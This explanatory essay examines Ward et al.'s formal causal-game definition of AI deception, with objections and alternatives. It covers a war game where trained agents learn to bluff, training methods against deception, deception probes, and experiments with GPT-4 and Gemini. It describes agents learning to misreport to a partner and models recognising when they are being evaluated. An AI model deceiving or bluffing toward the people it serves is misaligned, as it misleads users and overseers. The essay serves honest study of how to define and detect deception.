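# Ward et al.'s causal-game definition of AI deception: its assumptions, objections to it and the alternatives

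## What does the definition say, and how does it judge a simple case?

In their 2023 paper *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed a formal definition of deception for AI systems. People ordinarily understand deception to involve beliefs and intentions, but they dispute whether machines have either. The definition replaces both terms with tests of how an agent behaves, and how it would have behaved had things been different, in a mathematical model of the situation. Given such a model, one can calculate whether one agent deceives another.

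A definition of this kind is useful in both law and research. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, note that the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort behaviour and cause significant harm. They also cite a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception. Their scheme for grading the risks of deception research uses Ward et al.'s 2023 definition to determine what falls within its scope.

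### The philosophers' definition

Ward et al.'s formal definition derives from a philosophical one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon sets out the traditional view that deceiving people means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

Deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner lied without deceiving anyone about where the comrade was. A person can also deceive without lying, or without saying anything, for instance by packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

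Philosophers have proposed many amendments. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe the proposition is true. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. On Carson's version, Michael has deceived her. Carson and others also count causing someone to *keep* a false belief that they would otherwise have dropped. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan include omissions too, such as knowingly leaving someone's mistake uncorrected. Mahon would add that the deceiver must work through evidence, so drugging Ben into believing in vampires would not count as deceiving him.

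### Structural causal games

Ward et al. (2023) use structural causal games to make the idea computable. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the full theory. It combines Judea Pearl's causal models, which show what would change if someone altered one part of a system, with game theory, which studies agents who take each other's choices into account.

A structural causal game starts with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has three kinds of variables: chance variables, which represent facts about the world; decision variables, each of which belongs to an agent; and utility variables, which are numbers that also belong to agents. The model treats each agent as trying to maximize the total of its own utility variables, on average. A rule fixes the value of every chance and utility variable, given its causes and some random input.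 Decision variables have no such rule (Kenton et al., *Discovering Agents*, 2022). The agent supplies one by choosing a policy, which determines what it does based on what it observes. A setting is one full assignment of the random inputs, and together with everyone's policies it determines everything that happens.

An intervention is a change that someone makes to one part of the model from outside, to see what else changes. Unlike in ordinary causal models, the timing matters. Agents know about a change made before they choose their policies and can adapt to it, but they can't change their policies in response to one made afterwards. The 2023 definitions of belief and intention depend on how an agent *would* adapt, so a change made after the agent has chosen can't show whether it meets them.

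### The three conditions

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition like this. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

A proposition here is a statement about the values of variables, such as "S is strong". The definition follows Carson in requiring only that the deceiver, S, does not believe the proposition is true, whereas the traditional account requires S to believe it is false.

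"Believes" has a technical meaning here. An agent accepts a proposition when it acts as if it had observed that the proposition is true. It believes the proposition if it accepts it and would act differently on observing that it is false. A driver who slows down for a bend because she thinks it is icy meets both conditions: she drives as she would if she had seen ice, and she would have kept her speed if she had seen dry road. A driver who drives slowly round every bend in all weather meets only the first. Starace and colleagues describe the agent's belief in such cases as "unidentifiable from its behavior". They also report two results from the 2023 paper, that an agent can't believe both a proposition and its negation, and that it has no false beliefs about what it directly observes.

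Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on what it would have done if that outcome had been certain anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a follow-up by the four original authors and Matt MacDermott, gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money had been coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway.

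The formal test compares the agent's actual policy, π, with a reference policy, π̂, which it could have followed instead. In simplified notation, the agent intentionally causes an outcome O when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{O_{\pi}}]$$

The left side is what the agent expects to get from its actual policy, π. The right side is what it would expect to get from the reference policy, π̂, if O turned out as it does under π. When the right side is at least as large as the left, securing O was the agent's reason for preferring π to π̂.

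The definition also requires holding fixed only the outcomes and settings needed to satisfy the inequality. Holding extra outcomes fixed would again count side effects like Alice's car as intended, and holding extra settings fixed would count lucky results as intended too. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who signals to enemy submarines to send them into a minefield. In some settings the signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield on its own. The spy wanted that result but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

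### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues devised a game for testing two training methods against deception, and it's simple enough to work through by hand. One player, S, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S can see its own type, but the other player, T, can't. S defends or retreats, and T sees which before deciding whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack. Whether or not T attacks, S also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

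Suppose T attacks only if S retreats. A strong S should defend, since that earns 3. A weak S that retreats gets the action it prefers but is attacked, so it earns 1, whereas defending earns it 2. So S does best to defend whatever its type. If S always defends, T can do no better than never attacking, which is right nine times in ten. The two policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its policy alone.

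S has only four deterministic policies, so it's easy to list what each earns on average:

| S's policy | T attacks only if S retreats | T certain not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Reversed: retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, and honesty earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If T were certain not to attack, honesty would earn 3 in either case, so S would switch to it. By the test above, S therefore intentionally causes T not to attack. The result depends on the reference policy. With "always retreat" in place of honesty, the test fails, because retreating would earn only 2.1 even if T were certain not to attack. A different utility for S could also change the result.

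Guaranteeing that T holds back when S is weak is enough, because an honest, strong S is already safe. So S intentionally causes T to hold back only when S is weak, which is also the only time that "S is strong" is false.

T believes that S is strong, because it holds off, as it would if it had observed that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. When S is weak, this belief is false. The last condition is that S does not believe that it is *strong*. The published walk-through mistakenly states that S does not believe that it is *weak*, though the checking algorithm in the same paper uses the correct condition. With this error corrected, a weak S still deceives T about its strength under the definition.

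T may be less fooled than the verdict suggests. S always defends, so defending gives T no information, and a T that understands the game puts the probability that S is strong at 0.9 both before and after seeing S's move. T knows that S may be weak. It counts as believing "S is strong" because it would hold off at any probability above one half, and acceptance doesn't distinguish 0.51 from certainty. When S is weak, it withholds the retreat that would have revealed its weakness. In the terms of Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this looks most like causing T to keep a false belief, which many philosophers count as deception. A stricter reader might say that S only kept T from learning the truth. Either way, S gains 0.1 on average compared with honesty, and T loses 0.1.

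### Where the conditions and ordinary deception come apart

Neither of the two objections that follow comes from a published source. Both result from applying the restated conditions to simple cases.

In the war game, a weak S can see that it is weak, so it knows this in the ordinary sense. But S defends whether it sees strength or weakness, so its behaviour shows nothing about what it believes. Under the definition, a weak S *accepts* that it is strong, because it acts just as it would if it had observed strength. It doesn't count as believing this only because it would act the same way if it observed weakness. By the same reasoning, it doesn't believe that it is weak either. The mistaken sentence in the walk-through is therefore true, and the mistake is that it doesn't bear on the condition.

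The requirement that S not believe the proposition thus covers indifference to the truth as well as disbelief. Carson would accept this, given what he says about Michael and the bridge. But Carson's version and the formal conditions disagree about a ferry clerk who sincerely thinks the ferry is safe, and who would have told passengers so anyway because he earns a commission. The ferry is unsafe, and a passenger boards on his word. Most people would call the clerk wrong, and perhaps careless. He isn't a deceiver on Carson's version, because he believes what he says, but he is one under the formal conditions, because his words don't vary with the ferry's safety and he therefore doesn't count as believing that it is safe.

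A defender of the definition can reply that the clerk's belief would show in his other decisions, such as whether he lets his own children board. That seems right, but the verdict on the clerk then depends on whether the model includes that second decision.

The condition is awkward to tighten. In an appendix, Starace and colleagues interpret it to mean that the algorithm's behaviour would differ if the proposition were actually true. On this reading the ferry clerk does not count as deceptive, since the clerk would have said the same about a safe ferry. Unfortunately, neither does S, which would also defend if it were strong. Bluffers often do exactly what they would do if the false proposition were true, so a definition with this reading would miss many bluffs. Starace and colleagues also distinguish deception from persuasion by saying that a persuader operates as though the proposition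 is true, which would apparently make S a persuader. Their plainer statement of the condition, that S does not believe the proposition, avoids the problem and is the better one to use.

The other objection is that the formal conditions require S to cause T's decision, and require T to have a false belief, but don't connect the two. The traditional definition requires the deceiver to cause the false belief.

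In a hypothetical example, a shop that usually discounts its umbrellas is charging full price today. A buyer who hasn't looked at the tag assumes the usual discount. He wants an umbrella only if it's going to rain, and only at the lower price. The seller's utility is 1 if he buys and 0 otherwise. She truthfully tells him that it's going to rain, which she would do at either price, and he buys.

The seller intentionally causes the purchase, because speaking earns her 1 and silence earns her 0, but silence would also earn her 1 if the sale were certain. The buyer believes that the umbrella is discounted, since he acts as if he had seen a discount and would have kept his money if he had seen the full price. His belief is false. The seller doesn't believe that the umbrella is discounted, because her behaviour doesn't depend on the price. She meets all three conditions, so under the definition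 she deceives him about the price, though she never mentioned it.

If she noticed his mistake and kept quiet, Chisholm and Feehan could call that deception by omission, and some people would agree. But the conditions don't require her to have noticed. A seller with no idea what the buyer thinks about the price would also meet them, and it's hard to see how she has deceived anyone.

One repair is to add the condition that T would not have held the false belief if S had followed the reference policy. This works in the war game, where an honest, weak S retreats and T attacks, but it doesn't quite work in the umbrella example. If the seller stays silent, the buyer buys nothing at either price, so his opinion about the price doesn't affect what he does. Under the behavioural test he then has no belief about the price, and the seller's forecast appears to have created one. To get the right answer,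 the modeller would have to give the buyer another choice that depends on the price even when he expects no rain.

The trouble probably comes from how the definition treats belief. A structural causal game has a variable for what T decides but none for what T believes, so T's belief has to be inferred from how T's decision would change. The intention test works by holding the values of variables fixed, which it can do for T's decision but not for T's belief.

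## How much depends on the chosen causal model and utilities?

In the war game, a weak S that defends counts as deceiving T because S gains when T doesn't attack. Without that gain, S would no longer count as deceiving T, even if both behaved exactly as before. Suppose a "stubborn" S gets a utility of 1 for defending, whether it is weak or strong, and is unaffected by attacks. Like the original, "cautious" S, it always defends. T therefore sees the same moves, still does best by never attacking, and still falsely believes that a weak S is strong.

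The stubborn S gets a utility of 1.0 from always defending and 0.9 from honesty, whatever T does. Guaranteeing that T will hold off doesn't raise the utility of honesty, so the stubborn S does not intentionally cause T to hold off and therefore does not deceive anyone. A different reference policy wouldn't change this, since every alternative earns less than 1.0. Records of a thousand games would look the same for both versions of S, and only the utility the modeller chose makes one of them a deceiver.

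This seems right, since a garrison that holds its fort out of pride isn't bluffing, even if it scares off the enemy. But it is hard to tell from behaviour which kind of S one is dealing with. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The paper shows that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and outputs that policy regardless. An S that always defends could be a competent planner that wants to avoid attacks, or a perversely bad one that wants T to attack.

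Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations include useless ones, such as an agent that wants nothing and happens to act this way. They also argue that any sensible explanation has a rival of about the same complexity in which the agent wants the opposite. The cautious and stubborn S are an easier case, because each chooses the best policy for its utility. An observer who can assume this can tell them apart by watching them in enough different environments, but no number of environments is enough without some assumption about the planner.

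### Drawing the graph

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to one of the agent's utilities. The stubborn S doesn't meet this condition because its utility doesn't depend on what T does, so its graph has no arrow from T's decision to S's utility. A modeller who leaves out that arrow, or the one from S's move to T's decision, rules out deception whatever numbers they then enter.

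The graph alone can't establish that an agent intends an outcome. A companion theorem shows that wherever such a path exists, some choice of rules and probabilities makes the outcome intended, but the actual ones may not.

Modellers can easily leave out a path that matters. *Discovering Agents* describes a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to stop content recommenders from nudging users towards extreme views, which they might do because extreme users click more predictably. The system would be rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. In the graph of this design, no path ran from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the system's utility, so the system appeared to have no incentive to change opinions. But developers commonly fit such user models to past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations change people. The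 system then adapts to the way users respond to its recommendations, which is the influence the proposal was meant to prevent. The graph is the same however the developers build the user model. If the recommender instilled false beliefs instead of extreme opinions, an analyst relying on the same graph would wrongly conclude that it was not deceptive.

The number of agents in the model also matters. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor acts on those predictions. If the modeller treats only the critic as an agent, it seems to have no incentive to influence the world, since its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. But a graph that treats the whole system as one agent shows that it steers the world towards reward.

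### Reference policies and settings

The result also depends on the reference policy. The simple test attributes intention to the cautious S when the reference policy is to be honest, but not when it is to always retreat. The definition requires only one suitable reference policy from a set that the agent could have followed. The modeller chooses this set, and a larger set makes intention easier to find.

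The full definition reduces this dependence by letting an agent act for several reasons at once. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The modeller can therefore hold several outcomes fixed together, provided that no smaller set would be enough.

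The cautious S also has two reasons to prefer always defending to always retreating: a strong S gets 1 for defending, and defending keeps T away. Suppose the graph has a separate variable for whether S takes the action that its type prefers. If the modeller guarantees both that T holds off and that a strong S counts as having taken its preferred action, always retreating earns 3.0, more than the 2.9 from always defending. With only the first guarantee it earns 2.1, and with only the second, 1.0. So S intends T to hold off even by this comparison, though a check that holds only T's decision fixed would miss it.

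Checking also takes a lot of computation. The war game has only two settings, strong and weak, but a model with thirty independent yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion. The modeller must find the smallest *sets* of these settings that pass the test.

In 2023 Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents in two games small enough to check every setting. One method removes the causal path by training S as though its move had no effect on T's decision. The other, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks it for deception in every setting, using the current safe policy as the reference, and S adopts the new policy only if it passes. In the war game, S learned to bluff without these methods but learned the honest policy with either one.

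The two methods gave different results in the second game. S sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends T a report, and T then bets on the number. S gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if T bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). With neither method, S learned to misreport on those occasions, and T still did best by trusting the reports. S learned to report truthfully every time with shielding, but learned nothing with path removal, because influencing T was its only source of reward. Sahbane and colleagues point out that path removal would also stop an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating with anyone.

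Ward et al. present shielding as a proof of concept, and its limits are severe. The games last one time step, T follows a fixed policy, and exhaustive checking might become intractable in larger problems. Shielding also needs a safe reference policy to start from, and the choice of that policy could let deception through. "Always retreat" seems safe because it never leads T to believe that S is strong. But if the program holds only T's decision fixed, "always defend" passes the check against "always retreat", so S can bluff.

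### Testing intention without a utility

Ward and colleagues address the problem of unknown utilities with a second definition, behavioural intention, which doesn't mention utilities. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is certain to happen anyway. As before, the modeller may hold fixed only as many outcomes and settings as necessary. Records of ordinary play can't distinguish the cautious S from the stubborn S, but when both are told that T will never attack, the cautious S switches to honesty while the stubborn S keeps defending.

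With a trained system, "telling" S about T may mean retraining S. S observes only its own type, so a frozen policy cannot take in new information about T. According to *Discovering Agents*, a frozen policy is generally not an agent, and the agent is the training process together with the policy. An experimenter would then have to retrain S against a T that never attacks, and any intention would belong to the whole process.

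An equivalence theorem shows that behavioural intention coincides with the original, utility-based kind if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that under every intervention it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility. It must also choose its policy over the reference policy only if its policy has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof uses the fact that fixing an outcome at the value it already has under π does not change what π earns. If an optimal agent then switches from π to π̂, π̂ must now earn at least as much as π, which is the inequality in the intention test. Conversely, if π̂ would earn more than π once the outcome is fixed, an optimal agent has to switch. If they would earn the same, the second condition makes it switch.

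Without robust optimality, the criterion for behavioural intention is too easy to meet. A stubborn S that miscalculated on hearing about T, and began to retreat when weak, would count as having intended T's restraint. Behaviour alone also can't establish that an agent is robustly optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observers have to supply this kind of assumption about the planner themselves.

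The second condition matters in an even simpler case. Suppose S gets 2 when T holds off and nothing for its own action. Always defending earns 2.0 and honesty earns 1.8, so S defends purely to ward off attack, which is a clear case of bluffing. If T is certain to hold off, both policies earn 2.0. Under the utility-based test, this tie counts as intention. But S now has no reason to prefer either policy, and if it keeps defending, there is no intention under the behavioural test.

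The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that S switches to the reference policy in a tie. *Discovering Agents* instead assumes that agents rank equally good policies in a fixed order, so if defending comes first, S never switches. In practice, an experimenter could give S a small penalty for defending. S would still defend against a T that might attack, and would stop once it learned that T wouldn't.

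Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game whose goal is to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. By default the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained this way, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it did intend to get the coin.

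The test is incomplete because checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible in CoinRun, so the result for the default agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. There is also nobody in CoinRun to deceive. But the example shows that a developer who wrote the reward may still not know the system's utility, because the system can learn to pursue something else that went along with the reward in training.

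The behavioural test still needs a causal model, and the observer and the agent have to share it. Ward and colleagues show why with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are two people. An observer whose model treats them as one person could wrongly conclude that Louis intended to kill the pedestrian.

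### Where the model could come from

*Discovering Agents* gives a procedure for finding the graph by experiment. The experimenter picks the variables, changes the rule behind each one in turn, lets any agents learn of the change, and records which other rules change in response. In one example, a mouse on ice chooses whether to go left or right for some cheese. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, the mouse changes its choice, which identifies the choice as a decision. If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the mouse would ignore the ice. Position therefore matters to the mouse only as a means, and getting the cheese is its utility.

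The procedure provably recovers the right graph under five assumptions. Two of them are that agents always play optimally and that the experimenter can replace any variable's rule with any deterministic one. Since the experiments would include changing T's rule so that T never attacks, the procedure should also distinguish the cautious S from the stubborn one.

The procedure doesn't choose the variables, though, and the choice affects the result. If the experimenter leaves out a utility, the procedure classifies that utility's causes as utilities instead. It also merges agents that share a utility. If a doctor lies to a patient purely for the patient's good, the procedure might treat the two as a single agent, which can't meet the definition of deception because the definition requires T to believe something that S does not.

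A more ambitious idea is to extract the model from the agent itself. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent able to do well after any of a large class of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An observer can reconstruct the model from the policies the agent adopts after each change. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal, and for agents that fall slightly short, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt list deception among the concepts whose formal definitions need causal models, and they present their result as a response to doubts that such models are practical to obtain.

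Richens and Everitt's proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment. This excludes every case of deception under Ward et al.'s definition, including the war game, because S can intend T's decision only if a path runs from S's decision through T's to S's utility. Richens and Everitt expected that others could lift the restriction, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They demonstrate their method in environments with several agents and identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full model.

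The utility is harder to establish than the causal model. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer already knows it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a general pattern in which an agent's policy and goal together reveal its model of the world, while its policy and model together reveal its goal. An observer who has only the policy can't simply combine the results, because assessing behavioural intention requires the model but not the utility, and the extraction theorem requires the utility to recover the model.

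Experiments can partly reduce the dependence on a chosen model and utilities, because the procedure in *Discovering Agents* identifies which variables are utilities without assuming them in advance. It recovers only the arrows of the causal graph, not the model's numerical values, but the behavioural test may need little more than the arrows and the ability to fix outcomes.

Someone with only records of past behaviour is much worse off. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. They then work out what this implies about its decisions in other environments. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and an observer wants to know which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure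 a second drug holds at a fixed level. Two internal models fit all the observations but favour opposite treatments.

Observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues find that nothing can be inferred about its choices in the new environment if nothing is known about how its real utility relates to the recorded one. The intention test requires this kind of inference, because it asks what S would do if T's decision were fixed. More records of S defending wouldn't answer that, but retraining S against a T that never attacks might.

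## Can a language model be credited with the beliefs and intentions the definition needs?

In the war game, the modeller writes down what S wants. Nobody does this for a language model, and many people doubt that such a system wants or believes anything. One response is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we credit a system with beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Google's Gemini is confused because it "thinks" she is using a different software tool. By crediting Gemini with this false belief, she can work out what to add to the prompt.

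The 2023 definition suits this approach. It uses acceptance in place of belief and a behavioural test for intention. Both concern what a system would do in other situations, which the stance is also meant to predict, and neither refers to anything inside the system.

The definition doesn't fully match the stance, though. Someone taking the stance can consider everything an agent does, including whether the ferry clerk lets his own children board, while the definition covers only the decisions in the causal game.

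The stance also leaves the content of beliefs rather vague. Smith and colleagues describe someone who has left a keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere in the house. A causal game requires a definite answer because the modeller lists each variable's possible values in advance, but another modeller could list different ones.

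### The case for crediting language models with beliefs

A sceptic can accept all this as a manner of speaking and still deny that the beliefs are real. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman think they are real. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein explains their view by comparing psychology to geology. Tectonic plates are real because the best geological theory uses them to explain the data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs and desires are real if the best theory of behaviour includes them. Goldstein thinks we should not call these beliefs "as if" beliefs, just as nobody calls tectonic plates "as if" objects.

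Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. This suits the definition well, since S in the war game has only four policies to choose from.

According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever make the bolder claim that ChatGPT is a cognitive agent on a par with humans, and hold that people make sense of chatbots by crediting them with many attitudes and abilities at once. The paper objects that they don't explore what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be. One possible answer, from Ward et al.'s definition, is that a chatbot intends an outcome if it would have written something different had that outcome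 been guaranteed anyway. But even if ChatGPT has intentions, showing that it intended a particular user to make a particular decision requires testing for that intention.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats an AI system as an agent only to the extent that it adjusts its behaviour as though it had beliefs and goals. Ward and colleagues likewise say that their behavioural test is more appropriate the better one can model a system as a rational agent. But their definition of deception gives a yes-or-no answer, even for a system that fits this model only roughly.

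### Must something inside the system carry the belief?

Representationalists hold that an agent believes something only if some inner structure stands for it, such as a sentence in a language of thought. On this view, good predictions aren't enough. Smith and colleagues disagree, holding that an inner representation might be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary.

Some philosophers argue that AI systems meet the stricter demand anyway. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, systems that use a language model to act and that keep representations in natural language. It concludes that they satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, use research into the internals of language models to argue that the models themselves meet key conditions of several theories of representation. *AI Wellbeing*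 grants that psychofunctionalists, who think a belief must play the detailed role it has in human psychology, could still deny that language agents have beliefs, because the agents are built so differently from people.

If there is an inner state, researchers might hope to read it directly by training probes, which are classifiers that use a model's internal activations to label its output as honest or deceptive. Labelling a training example as deceptive already requires a judgement about what the model believes and wants, and a probe trained on badly labelled examples may learn to detect the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues credit Levinstein and Herrmann with an earlier discussion of problems with labelling. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that evidence from inside a model needs to be combined with behavioural evidence.

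Even with perfect labels, there may be no consistent internal pattern for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that might play discovered attacks often enough that an opponent should expect them. The program finds each attack through a new search, and no component represents "discovered attack", so a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a single inner cause. If deception worked this way in a language model, an interpretationist could still call it deception, but a probe might miss it.

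For the definition, the representationalist's objection is mostly about the word "belief". Replacing it with "acceptance" throughout would leave every calculation unchanged. The objection has more force as a worry about prediction. A huge table of stored answers could pass any finite set of tests and then do anything on the next one. Smith and colleagues note that storing every output of even GPT-3, a 2020 model, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no real model is such a table. But a model could still rely on many separate habits, and then a test in one situation would be weak evidence of how it would behave in the next.

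### Role play

Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, warns against using words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems. He and his co-authors have also described language models as playing roles. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, develop this point with the example of an actor. A good actor can improvise as a gangster who betrays his friends, but the audience can't learn from this what the actor wants or what he will do after the show. A language model can also take on many characters, and it may have no character of its own.

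Goldstein replies that it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs belonging to the whole model. He and Lederman treat each conversation as roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. This agent is a reasonable choice for S in a causal game, since a game models one situation. But if S is the agent in one conversation, showing that S deceived someone doesn't show that the model will deceive anyone in the next conversation.

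*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into the animals' signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think mentalistic language now causes similar problems. One study found that models can tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations, and its title used the word "know", as in models often "know" when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

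They don't want to ban such language, and they commend Ward et al.'s 2023 formal framework for its careful definition of deception. But their own standard is stricter: they say that a deceiver must privately maintain an accurate picture of the truth, and that researchers should be cautious where they can't establish this by experiment. The 2023 conditions require only that S not believe the falsehood, and a weak S in the war game meets them without showing any sign of an accurate picture.

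### The GPT-4 demonstrations of 2024

Language models are easier to test than S in the war game because one can tell them something by adding a sentence to the prompt, whereas telling S that T will never attack may mean retraining it. Ward and colleagues used prompts in this way to test OpenAI's GPT-4. They argued that GPT-4 is roughly the kind of agent their behavioural test assumes, because it adapts to its prompt across many tasks.

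In one case, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, it told him to chew the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. By the behavioural test, this is evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical help.

In another experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed that a banana was a good choice if the user had already mentioned one, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. The apple served as a control, showing that mentioning just any fruit didn't stop the hints. In a further version, the prompt said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first,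 then "banana", so it counted as intending the means as well as the end.

The test went wrong in the third case. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text into English. The text gave instructions for making something dangerous, and GPT-4 translated it. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user named the dangerous thing and said he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach the user how to make the dangerous thing, since it refused once he would know how anyway.

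Ward and colleagues offer two readings. On the first, GPT-4 hadn't connected the French text with anything dangerous until the new sentence mentioned the danger, just as Louis didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. GPT-4 therefore didn't intend to teach anyone anything dangerous. On the second, GPT-4 understood the text all along, but the mention of danger led it to give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, the teaching may have been intentional.

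The second reading does not seem to support that verdict. The intention test depends on what an agent would do if the outcome were certain *and its goals stayed the same*. If the added sentence changed GPT-4's goals, the refusal is weak evidence of why it translated the text in the first place. It may have wanted only to give the user the translation he asked for, with his new knowledge as a side effect, like Alice's car.

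The same problem can arise whenever an experimenter intervenes through a prompt. An intervention in a causal game changes one rule and leaves the rest alone. A sentence added to a prompt may fix the intended outcome, but it may also change how the model represents the situation or what it is trying to do. Controls can help. Here, a control prompt could name the dangerous thing without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the user's knowledge would not be needed to explain the refusal.

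### Beliefs that change with the context

Smith and colleagues accept the intentional stance but find it hard to apply to language models. They wanted clear examples of strategic deception, in which a system acts because of the effect its action will have on someone's beliefs. Simpler behaviour can look the same. For example, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

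One of their experiments tested a model's beliefs about itself. They told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed. If so, Gemini was being honest when it falsely said "I am Qwen", and a researcher would be wrong to label the statement a lie just because Gemini gives a different answer elsewhere.

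Other prompts seem to produce role-play instead. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for how readily models lie, the model is a secret agent and the President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. When asked separately, most of the models tested rated most of MASK's prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users, and Gemini often named an AI safety researcher as the likely author. Under the 2023 definition, no one is obviously deceived in such a scene, because the President is fictional and the real user knows what the prompt says.

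A model that gives a wrong answer is sometimes just following instructions awkwardly. In one test, a user says that a correct answer will help him build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. Someone trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain this to him.

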